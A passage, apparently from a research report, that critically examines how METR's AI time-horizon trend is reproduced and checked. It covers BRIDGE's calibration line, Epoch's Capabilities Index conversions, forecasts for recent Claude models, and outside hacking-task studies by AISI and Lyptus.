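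Berkson error would affect BRIDGE too. If tasks of different true lengths are all assigned a length of eight hours, the calibration line is slightly too flat and the doubling time slightly too long. The effect is probably minor, because only seven of the 170 tasks are assigned that length.

Noise matters most for 80% horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the best system's 80% horizon at about six minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's 42 minutes. In the comments, a statistician who does some work with METR said his own model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that estimated times explain much of the difference, because the published analysis treats the noise in them as real variation in how hard tasks are for AI systems, while he had handled timed and estimated tasks separately. These two analyses used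 largely the same tasks, though mostly different runs, and their 80% horizons were more than ten times apart, so a reproduction that matches METR at 80% has matched one of several defensible answers.

### Moving the calibration line

BRIDGE's line can also be wrong even if every human time is right. With the published slope, a six-month doubling time implies that ability rises by 1.70 units a year. That rise comes from the AI results, so we can hold it fixed and calculate the doubling time that other lines would give.

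| Calibration line | Human time per unit of difficulty | Doublings per unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | 2.0 times | 1.00 | 7.1 months |
| As published | 2.26 times | 1.18 | 6.0 months |
| Steeper | 2.6 times | 1.38 | 5.1 months |
| Same data, difficulty regressed on time | 2.74 times | 1.45 | 4.9 months |

Chance in the choice of tasks could produce lines nearly as flat or steep as those in the table, even without any mistake in the human times. The standard error of a regression slope, as a fraction of the slope, is √((1 − R²) / (R² · (n − 2))), where n is the number of tasks. With an R² of 0.81 and 170 independent tasks, this is 3.7%, which gives a 95% range of about 7% either way, or 5.6 to 6.5 months. But many of METR's tasks are similar to one another. Zhao counts 50 families in the original set, and if each family counted as one observation, the range would widen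 to about 14% either way, or 5.3 to 7.0 months.

Reversing the direction of the regression makes the line steeper by a factor of 1/R² (last row of the table). If ρ is the correlation between log human time and difficulty, and σt and σd are their standard deviations, then predicting time from difficulty, as BRIDGE does, gives a slope of ρ · σt/σd. Predicting difficulty from time gives ρ · σd/σt, and inverting that line so that it converts difficulty into time gives σt/(ρ · σd). The second slope is 1/ρ² times the first, and for a straight-line fit ρ² equals R². With an R² of 0.81, six months becomes 6 × 0.81, or about 4.9 months.

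BRIDGE's line gives the typical human time for tasks of a given difficulty, which is what a team needs to estimate how long an untimed task takes. METR's horizon is the human time at which a system succeeds half the time, so it depends on how difficult tasks of a given length typically are. The regression of difficulty on time therefore matches METR's definition more closely, and the figure to compare with METR's is nearer to 4.9 months than to six.

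But timing noise makes the reversed line too steep. If the scatter around the line comes partly from noise and partly from real differences between tasks, the best estimate of the doubling time is between 4.9 and 6 months. METR's own doubling time since 2019 on the old tasks is 195.8 days, or 6.4 months. Both studies still find that horizons double in about half a year, but their results agree less closely than the headline numbers do.

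### A bend in the line

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight calibration line with a flexible curve, the same for every AI system, and checked whether the curve predicted success better on families of tasks left out of the fit. The curved models did better than the straight line on all 12 combinations of scoring rules and weightings they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for the curve depends on the pooled results.

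The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes of human time, the range where human time is the poorest guide to difficulty. Almost four of the nearly 12 doublings in METR's original trend, or about a third, fall in that range. A bend in the middle of the trend leaves its two ends roughly where they were, so it should have little effect on the average doubling time over six years. Within those years, growth would be rapid during the flat stretch and slower on either side. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

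METR and BRIDGE both assume a straight line, so their agreement is no evidence for one. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled item response abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons. When they converted the abilities into time through the fitted curve, which they consider the better conversion, the match with METR got worse. So a reproduction based on item response theory may agree with METR partly because it makes the same simplification.

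Nguyen and Fithian found the bend without collecting new data. The same approach could not reveal an error in the human times, which they explicitly assume METR measured well. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether the flat stretch reflects errors in those times or tasks that really are about equally hard for AI systems.

BRIDGE's line is also weak at the long end because the difficulty of long tasks is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because such tasks could be slightly too hard or far too hard, which makes their estimated difficulty unreliable. METR's longest tasks are close to this situation, since the strongest system with results on them in BRIDGE is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour. For tasks of eight hours or more, BRIDGE therefore pairs human times that are often estimates with difficulties that are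 based on few successes.

An error that varies with task length can also look like a change in the speed of progress. If METR overestimates human completion times by a larger factor for longer tasks, steady exponential growth in the true horizon will appear to accelerate. If it underestimates them by a larger factor, real acceleration can look like steady growth. Researchers therefore need reliable human times for long tasks to tell whether the trend is exponential or faster.

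They also need data that favour one curve over the other, and the existing data may not. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two curves that allow faster growth, and one that levels off. All four predicted the results in METR's revised data about equally well, but their forecasts differ. On average, the straight line reaches a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028 and the fastest curve reaches it in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never does. A commenter involved in METR's analysis replied that the older systems, back to GPT-2, would probably favour the straight line or something close to it. The author then added those systems and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although the data now showed a kink that no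 single smooth curve handled easily.

The analysis treats human times as exactly known, and its author warns that this makes the ranges around the forecasts too narrow. A reproduction that finds another good exponential fit to METR's data adds little support for exponential growth in particular, because an exponential is only one of the shapes that fit.

### Errors that a reproduction can expose

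A reproduction can reveal mistakes in the parts of the original method that it replaces. BRIDGE replaced METR's curve fitting, which did contain a mistake. METR's software included regularization, a penalty on large values used to keep estimates from becoming extreme. METR found that the penalty had made every success curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones, which makes a trend too steep. METR's March 2026 correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

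BRIDGE does not use METR's fitted curves, so this mistake could not pass into it. But comparing the two doubling times would not have revealed the mistake. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. Spread over the nearly 12 doublings of the original trend, it changes a seven-month doubling time by less than a week, far less than the existing gap between the studies. A larger mistake would have been easier to detect. If a flaw in METR's method had inflated the growth rate by half, the true doubling time would have been about ten months, and a different method would probably not have given six.

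Comparing the horizons of individual systems is a more sensitive test, because a flawed method can badly distort one system's horizon while leaving the trend intact. METR's curve predicts that a system as strong as Claude Opus 4.6 should almost never fail a very short task, so its occasional failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task below 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. In BRIDGE's statistical model, by contrast, turning a failure into a success can only raise a system's estimated ability, as long as the difficulties and discriminations of the tasks stay the same. A system whose horizon differs sharply between the two methods would be a good place to look for such effects.

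BRIDGE is also partly protected from stray failures in METR's runs, because it counts a task as completed if at least half of the repeated runs succeeded. If two of eight runs crash for technical reasons and the other six succeed, METR's success rate drops to 75% while BRIDGE still records a success.

Faults that affect most runs do pass through. METR's January 2026 revision indicates how large they might be, because METR changed the software it uses to run the systems and tested both versions on the old tasks. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new, and o3 had 94 and 78 minutes. METR found that both systems scored significantly higher with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them better. BRIDGE uses METR's original runs of GPT-4o, one of the six systems that link METR's tasks to the other benchmarks. METR could find this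 sensitivity only by running the systems again, not by reanalysing the old runs.

The revision also showed the effect of the task collection, because the trend since 2023 came out faster. It was a weaker test of the human times. Zhao notes that the two versions share 155 tasks and are therefore "not independent replications". METR changed the human times of only 26 of those tasks, so a stretch in the human times of the other 129 would have carried over into the revised trend.

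## Checking whether the borrowed calibration holds on new tasks and models

A team that borrows METR's scale can still test it by making predictions. If the calibration line is right, it should roughly predict how long humans take on tasks outside METR's collection. If a conversion built on METR's published horizons is right, it should predict a new AI system's horizon before METR measures it. BRIDGE includes predictions of human times, while most predictions of horizons come from Epoch AI's index.

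### Predicted times for software issues

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software issues, which its annotators sorted into four time ranges. Liu and colleagues used the calibration line to predict how long each issue would take a human, then checked whether the prediction fell in the annotators' range.

| Annotators' range | Issues | Share BRIDGE got right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
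| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |
| All | 500 | 41.6% |

BRIDGE is right less often than a constant guess of "15 minutes to 1 hour", which would be correct for 52% of the issues. But its predictions do give some information about which issues take longer. Liu and colleagues report that the median prediction rises from each range to the next. The predictions have a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.23, where a constant guess would score 0 and perfect agreement 1. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the issue descriptions. It got 6.6% right and overestimated every issue in the shortest range.

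BRIDGE mostly errs the other way, predicting times that are too short. Its predictions for these issues centre on 4 to 15 minutes, while the annotators put more than half of them between 15 minutes and an hour. The 77% for the shortest range is less impressive than it looks, because any prediction under 15 minutes counts as correct there, so a line that underestimates every task will do well. The underestimates may come partly from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely separates shorter tasks from longer ones.

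The predictions would also be too short if the six systems that link METR's tasks to the rest were better at software issues than at METR's tasks. The same bias would shorten the newer systems' horizons, which would make BRIDGE's doubling time too long. However, the annotators' ranges are estimates rather than timings, so errors in them may explain some of the gap.

### Predicted times for hacking puzzles

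Cybench has recorded times instead of ranges. BRIDGE's predictions were between half and double the recorded time for 12 of 13 tasks (92.3%). The R² was 0.45, so the predictions had 45% less squared error than always guessing the average. Gemini 3 Pro, the better of the two language models the team asked for estimates, was within the same range for five of the 13 tasks.

With only 13 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 64% to almost 100%. The sample also leaves out the tasks that would have tested the line hardest, because the team kept only those that at least one model had solved. Cybench's recorded times range from under five minutes to more than 24 hours, but the team's plot of the 13 tasks covers only one minute to four hours. The result therefore applies only to tasks that AI systems can already do.

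Cybench and METR also measure time differently. Cybench uses the time until the first contestants solved the puzzle, while METR averages the successful attempts of professionals it hired. Cybench's times are shortened because the fastest solver in a contest will usually beat a typical professional, but lengthened because contestants may work on other puzzles first. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the close match in minutes could partly be luck.

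Matching within a factor of two is also too loose a test to ensure that the doubling time is right. Suppose METR's human times are stretched with an exponent g of 1.25, and the line is exactly right for a 16-minute task. The line would then predict about 3 minutes for a 4-minute task and 90 minutes for a 64-minute task. Both predictions would pass, but the true doubling time would be 7.5 months instead of six.

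A wider range of task lengths would make a stretch easier to detect, but neither benchmark has one. Annotators estimated that only 45 of the 500 software issues take more than an hour, and only three take more than four. Neither check covers tasks that take a few seconds, which set the horizons of the oldest systems. For tasks between a few minutes and an hour or so, the line gives roughly the right order of magnitude and tends to put longer tasks above shorter ones, but there is almost nothing to compare METR's timings with outside that range.

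Liu and colleagues also looked at their predictions for MLE-bench, which has no recorded times. They predict that winning a medal in a machine-learning competition mostly takes between 4 and 64 hours, far longer than submitting a valid entry. This ordering is sensible but doesn't test the line much. Winning a medal requires a valid entry, so medals will come out as harder on almost any scale.

### Work where human time is a poor guide

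The calibration line can give meaningful times on a new benchmark only if longer tasks there are harder for AI systems, and by about as much as on METR's tasks. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks. One plausible reason is that a person has to watch a long video to answer even an easy question about it, so the human time depends more on the length of the video than on the difficulty of the question.

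The relation is also weak for many office tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks. They had a pool of 41 language models attempt examples of these tasks and collected more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. The raters reported how long each task takes and judged the responses, which counted as successful if a manager would accept them without edits.

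Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of success curve as METR and found it nearly flat. Making a task ten times longer lowered the chance of success by only about 6.6 percentage points, starting from 60%. In about half of the job families, the slope was indistinguishable from zero. In the others, a tenfold increase in length lowered the chance of success by between 3.5 and 9.7 points. By comparison, a system with a slope of b = 0.6 in METR's formula, which is typical of the systems METR measured, would drop from 50% to about 12% on a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relation between performance and task length is "not portable across labor market domains".

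Some of this flatness may come from noise in the raters' time reports, since noise in human times flattens a success curve, as it does in METR's method. But the slope is about one-seventh of that in the METR example, and the tasks range from under a minute to over a week, so the noise would have to be enormous to explain all of the flatness.

A time horizon is hard to interpret when the curve is this flat. With time measured in minutes, the pooled curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours. An improvement of six or seven percentage points at every task length would move that crossing point to about 1,000 hours. This flatness is the main reason Mertens and colleagues get a doubling time of only 2.7 months for task length, even though success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

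BRIDGE applies METR's line to GDPval, whose tasks come from 44 occupations and are much like the ones Mertens and colleagues studied. The predicted human times cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, but BRIDGE has no recorded times to check them against. Most tasks in the O\*NET survey took people between one and ten hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap in times is large enough to doubt that a typical GDPval task takes a professional ten minutes. It is safer to read the prediction as meaning that the task is about as hard for AI systems as one of METR's ten-minute tasks.

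This matters less for BRIDGE's trend than for its claim to predict how long tasks take. The 50% horizons come from the abilities of AI systems, so a wrong human time for a GDPval task doesn't affect them. But it does limit the horizons to the kind of work in METR's collection, so a two-hour horizon means two hours of that kind of work. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

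### Turning Epoch's index into hours

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which resembles item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. The expected score of a system on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks.

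To express C in time, Ho and colleagues took the systems for which METR had published horizons. They fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of these systems, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, and the conversion is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

GPT-5, for example, has a C of 2.65, which gives 181 minutes, compared with METR's 137.

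The combined score predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough systems in common with METR, the median R² was 0.62. The R² for SWE-bench Verified was negative, so predictions from that benchmark alone were worse than guessing the average. This casts some doubt on BRIDGE, which places its best system using only SWE-bench Verified. The comparison isn't decisive, because BRIDGE uses the result on each issue, while Ho and colleagues used only the overall percentage, which contains less information.

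The conversion also turns growth in C into a doubling time. The horizon doubles with every ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188, units of C, and the best systems gained 0.55 units a year. That is 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give about five months in their text and about four in a footnote, and the footnote matches their formula. Five months is at the slow end of the range implied by their confidence interval for the growth rate.

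The published index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, Epoch AI's estimate that the top score has recently grown by about 15 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. Its later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

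The four-month estimate is weak independent evidence for METR's recent trend because the figure of five points per doubling was derived from METR's own horizons. Suppose METR had found that horizons doubled every eight months, or 1.5 times a year, while the index rose by 15 points a year. The regression would then have given about ten points per doubling, and the conversion would have returned eight months. Over the period used for the fit, the conversion approximately reproduces whatever pace METR measured.

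### Borrowed timings and borrowed horizons

BRIDGE and the index conversion both borrow from METR, but at different stages. BRIDGE takes the human times of individual tasks and does its own estimation. The conversion takes METR's finished horizons, which reflect everything METR did to produce them, including its choice of tasks, scaffolds and curve fitting. For example, a conversion fitted before March 2026 includes the regularization mistake that METR corrected that month, while BRIDGE avoids it.

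The calibration points also differ in kind. BRIDGE fits its line to 170 tasks, which have no release dates, while the conversion fits its line to AI systems, whose horizons already contain the trend. There are also far fewer systems than tasks. Ho and colleagues had roughly twice as many systems as the 13 or fewer they had for some single benchmarks.

In one respect, the index relies less on METR's data than BRIDGE does. BRIDGE has only METR's runs for the oldest systems, while the index draws on many benchmarks outside METR. The index's growth in its own units is therefore mostly separate evidence. Converting the index into hours is the only step that removes this advantage.

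### How the forecasts turned out

Ho and colleagues tested their fit on systems held out at random, so the fit usually included both weaker and stronger systems than the ones being predicted. Forecasting the horizon of a new frontier system is a harder test, because that system is stronger than almost everything in the fit and the fitted line may not hold at that level.

Successful forecasts would show that performance on other benchmarks keeps a stable relation to METR's results. Even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't show that METR's human times are right, because METR uses largely the same times for the old horizons that calibrate the forecast and for the new horizon that tests it. If those times are too long, the forecast and the measured horizon will both be too long.

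Mordi reported that in December 2025 Epoch AI used its index to predict horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro. The R² between the index and METR's earlier results was 0.92. *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025) gives the same three forecasts, so they were made by mid-December. METR then measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Epoch AI's forecast for the model was a little over half that.

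However, METR's measurement was very uncertain. On the original tasks, the upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate (METR, 2026). If the lower end was below the estimate by a similar factor, it was about an hour, and the forecast was well inside the range.

BRIDGE gives Opus 4.5 an even shorter horizon of about two hours. The study lists the model at its medium setting, which may explain part of the difference from METR. But BRIDGE also predicted times that were too short for many software issues, and it used only software issues to evaluate Opus 4.5. We would expect both the short horizon and the short predicted times if the link between SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks is biased.

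In February 2026, an independent forecaster extended Epoch's index with four more benchmarks and estimated a time horizon of about 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, after using judgement to lower the forecasting model's output. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but its rough correction for noise in the human times would reduce that to between 7 and 9 hours. METR's measurement may therefore be less accurate than the forecast.

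Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview used a different version of the index, which includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic charts the scores in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's capabilities and risks. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the scores off the chart and fits a line relating them to METR's time horizons. The fit at 50% success has an R² above 0.99. The predicted horizons for Mythos Preview are 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

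An R² that high is weaker evidence than it seems. The fit can use only systems with both a score on Anthropic's chart and a published horizon, and there are probably few of these. Ho and colleagues got 0.97 from a single mathematics benchmark with about ten systems, and warned that high correlations are easy to get from so few points. Two quantities that both rise steadily over time will also correlate strongly, even if neither predicts the other precisely.

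| System and success rate | Forecast | METR's measurement | Measurement divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | 2.6 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | About 8.7 hours | About 12 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (early version) | 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% | 40.3 hours | At least 16 hours (early version) | Unknown |

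The 80% forecast for Mythos Preview was too high, but METR had tested an early version of the model, while the forecast was for the version Anthropic launched in April. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* argues that this explains the miss, and notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The author, who has worked with METR and now works on Epoch's index, accepts that the forecast remains untested until METR measures the launch version. The 50% forecast can't be tested yet because METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

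The same post shows how much these forecasts depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it calculated the scores from 11 evaluations instead of 25. The refitted line lowered the forecasts for Mythos Preview to 33.8 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%, although the model had not changed. The new 80% forecast is still about one and a half times METR's figure for the early version.

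The three measurable misses are all smaller than one doubling. Estimates this accurate give a rough idea of a new system's horizon while METR is still testing it, but they can't settle how fast horizons are growing, because trends with doubling times of four and six months differ by only one doubling after a year.

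## Comparing with trends that do not use the original human times

If METR's human times were stretched, METR and BRIDGE would still agree, but a team that measured human times separately would get a different answer. Two organisations outside METR have collected such times, both for hacking tasks, and METR has repeated its analysis on benchmarks that other people timed.

### Hacking tasks with their own timings

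The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of self-contained hacking exercises in which an AI system must find and exploit a weakness in a target. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute got the human times by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best systems had doubled every 4.7 months since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in late 2024.

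AISI also fitted METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onward and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is the closest comparison for AISI's own 4.7 months, because the success level is the same and the period is nearly the same, although the two sets of AI systems differ slightly. METR's published figures are a poor match. AISI's 4.7 months looks fast next to METR's 204 days (6.7 months) at 80% since 2019, and slow next to its 89 days (2.9 months) at 50% since 2024.

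If AI systems improve equally fast at hacking and at software, and AISI's human times are right, then METR's times have a stretch g of 4.7/4.2, or about 1.12. Even this small gap may not reflect a real difference, because AISI's estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single system is left out. That range shows that no one system drives the result, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times or for chance in which tasks the suite includes.

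AISI's suite, like METR's, is weakest on long tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few timings for those six. The suite therefore provides little evidence about METR's timings of long tasks, which most need checking. The newest systems have also nearly exhausted the suite. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Both systems are well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI says it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend.

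AISI's computing budget probably makes its trend slower. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and notes that recent systems gain the most from a larger allowance. METR gave systems enough computing power on its own tasks for their performance to level off. AISI's estimate also depends on when it was made. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months, and its estimate changed over the next three months by far more than the present gap between AISI and METR.

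The other outside study, by the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research, gives slower rates. The firm used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

Lyptus took its method, but probably not its human times, from METR. In a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research asked security professionals to contribute time data to a study "replicating and extending METR's work". 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, which summarises a newsletter about the study, lists the study's seven source benchmarks, none of which is a METR collection. One is Cybench, so contest times like those in BRIDGE's check may have influenced some of the human times, but according to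 the summary, the ten professionals calibrated the estimates.

Lyptus's doubling time of 9.8 months differs from METR's six or seven largely because of GPT-2, the oldest system. Lyptus gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds, while METR gives it two seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lyptus gives 3.2 hours and METR about 12. The horizon therefore doubles 8.6 times between the two models in Lyptus's data and 14.4 times in METR's, and GPT-2 accounts for about two-thirds of that difference. Both estimates for GPT-2 could be right, since the shortest hacking tasks differ from METR's single-step tasks. But a doubling time fitted over seven years depends heavily on how long people are estimated to take on tasks that last a few seconds.

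Some of the gap since 2024 probably comes from the token budget. Lyptus's main results use a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rises from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is almost two doublings. If the larger budget helped only the newest systems, the doubling time since 2024 would fall from 5.7 months to about four. Older systems would presumably gain too, which would make the effect smaller.

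An earlier study of hacking, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months for models released over five years. The human times were expert estimates, and the best systems had a horizon of only six minutes. In the comments, Peters agreed that Cybench's times, the main anchor for his estimates on other hacking contests, are hard to compare with other human times. He thought this might explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. Peters and Lyptus both studied hacking without METR's tasks, but Peters's long-run rate was twice as fast as Lyptus's.

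### METR's checks on tasks that others timed

Neither outside study covers ordinary software work, which makes up most of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues' check on SWE-bench Verified does cover it, and they found a doubling time of under three months. That is somewhat shorter than the 3.6 months METR found on its original tasks for systems released since 2024, so the check gives no sign that METR's timings exaggerate the pace of progress.

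However, the two sets of human times describe different people. METR notes that the SWE-bench annotators estimated the time for an engineer who already knows the code, whereas METR's own times are for newcomers. Suppose a newcomer needs an extra 20 minutes to learn the code for each issue. Issues that take an insider 10 minutes and four hours would then take the newcomer 30 minutes and four hours 20 minutes. That range spans 4.6 doublings in insider time but only 3.1 in newcomer time, so the same AI progress across it would give a doubling time of 2.5 months in insider time and about 3.7 months in newcomer time. These figures are invented, but the engineer's familiarity with the code could plausibly account for the whole gap.

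METR's later study of nine benchmarks covers more kinds of work. For software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, 50% horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software had the longest doubling time, about 20 months, which METR calculated by a different method. METR did not find growth clearly slower than exponential in any of these areas.

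The human times in that study vary a lot in quality. For mathematics problems from one benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself with an app he built. For a mock version of the AIME, a 15-question, 180-minute school mathematics contest, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and adjusted for how often people get each one right. For the screen-based tasks, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations. METR regards any single result as fairly noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

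The study also used one number from METR's original tasks. Where only a benchmark's overall score was public, METR couldn't estimate both a system's horizon and the slope b of its success curve, so it assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.6. On a benchmark whose tasks are all of similar length, an increase of x in the log-odds of success raises the horizon by x/b doublings. A system that improves from 50% to 65% gains about 0.62 in log-odds, which is about one doubling if b is 0.6 and about half a doubling if b is 1.2.

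The assumed slope can carry a stretch in METR's human times over to benchmarks that don't rely on those times. Stretching the times by a factor of g divides the slope of METR's success curve by g, as shown earlier. If METR then applies that slope to another benchmark, it will count g doublings for every real one and get a doubling time that is too short by the same factor as its original result. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, has a slope well above 0.6, and METR found that assuming 0.6 made the benchmark's trend steeper than fitting the slope to the data. Benchmarks with results for individual tasks or difficulty levels are therefore the better check, because METR could estimate their slopes directly.

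| Study | Tasks | Source of human times | Period | Success level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, six tasks of eight hours or more | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| AISI's fit to METR's horizons | METR's | METR's | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | 291 hacking tasks | Ten security professionals | Since 2019; since 2024 | 50% | 9.8; 5.7 months |
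| Peters | Five hacking benchmarks | Expert estimates | About five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Kwa and colleagues, side check | SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' time ranges | To early 2025 | 50% | Under 3 months |
| METR, nine benchmarks | Software and reasoning | Mixed timings, estimates and assumptions | Varies, to 2025 | 50% | 2 to 6 months |
| METR, nine benchmarks | Tesla self-driving | Different method | Varies, to 2025 | Not comparable | About 20 months |

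### What the spread allows

These studies are good evidence of rapid, roughly exponential growth. Horizons doubled repeatedly in several fields, on tasks that METR did not write and with human times that METR did not collect. If the growth had come from some peculiarity of METR's timings, at least one of the other software, reasoning or hacking studies should have found horizons that grew linearly or levelled off.

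The support is weaker for a single, constant exponential. Lyptus finds much faster growth since 2024 than since 2019, and the newest systems in AISI's study are above its trend line. AISI fits an exponential curve but calls it an imperfect model. Each study has so few frontier systems that a gently accelerating curve would often fit about as well.

Agreement that growth is exponential also can't rule out a stretch in METR's times, because stretching the time scale turns one exponential into another. Only the rates can provide evidence against a stretch, and they differ by more than a factor of three even without the self-driving result. They do exclude a very large error. With a stretch of 2, METR's doubling time of 4.2 months would really be 8.4 months, and AISI should have found a figure near that unless AI systems were improving twice as fast at hacking as at METR's tasks. A stretch of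 1.2 would be undetectable given the differences in field, token budget and period.

Timing METR's own tasks again would be a better test than comparing hacking with software, where a different rate could come from either the human times or the field. A second team could hire its own professionals to do a sample of METR's tasks, especially the long ones, and reuse the existing AI runs, so that only the human times would change.

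### Growth in Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human times. Its units are arbitrary, but a change in its slope still indicates faster or slower progress, as Epoch AI explains.

Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's trend became steeper at about the same time. On its original tasks, horizons doubled about 1.8 times as fast for systems released since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019, although the comparison is loose because the longer period includes the shorter one. The index, which uses no human times, therefore shows an acceleration of similar size.

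But the two accelerations could have a common cause in the tests. METR's collection combines single-step tasks that take a few seconds with much longer tasks, which are roughly chains of steps that must all go right. If a system's success on each step improves from 95% to 97%, its success rises by two percentage points on a single-step task, but from 36% to 54% on a 20-step task. In log-odds, which METR's curve uses, the gain is still about 1.4 times as large on the long task. Steady improvement could therefore look slow while systems worked through the single-step tasks and faster once they moved on to longer ones, which is about when METR's trend steepens.

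Something similar may have happened to Epoch's index. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived that year. In the fit behind the index, these benchmarks separate strong systems from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Benchmark designers want to tell current systems apart, so they tend to choose tasks suited to those systems. If the new benchmarks tilted the index towards what the new models did best, the top score would rise faster even if general ability did not.

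METR and Epoch AI could share this error without sharing any data, because both began giving systems reasoning tests just as those systems became good at reasoning. Consistent with this, a group of mathematics benchmarks within the index shows acceleration in 2024, but WeirdML does not. WeirdML is a single machine-learning benchmark, so its trend is not affected by changes in the mix of tests.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, where tasks differ in length but have similar difficulty, suggests the same thing. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about nine minutes, inside that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. Part of the fast growth in between may come from crossing the flat stretch.

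The best reply is that a time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can do, not ability in equal steps. If the best systems went from 10-minute tasks to hour-long ones, task length rose sixfold, however easy that stretch was. The artefact would undermine the inference that progress in AI ability sped up in 2024. It would weaken much less the claim that growth in the length of feasible tasks sped up, though errors in METR's fitted curves could still distort individual horizons.

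Epoch's index also adjusts for how sharply each benchmark separates systems, which METR's curve does not, so sharper benchmarks alone should not make the index rise faster. The objection holds only if this adjustment fails, either because some benchmarks do not follow the S-shaped curve in the model or because the newer ones measure a different mix of skills. Both problems are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are large enough to produce a 90% acceleration.

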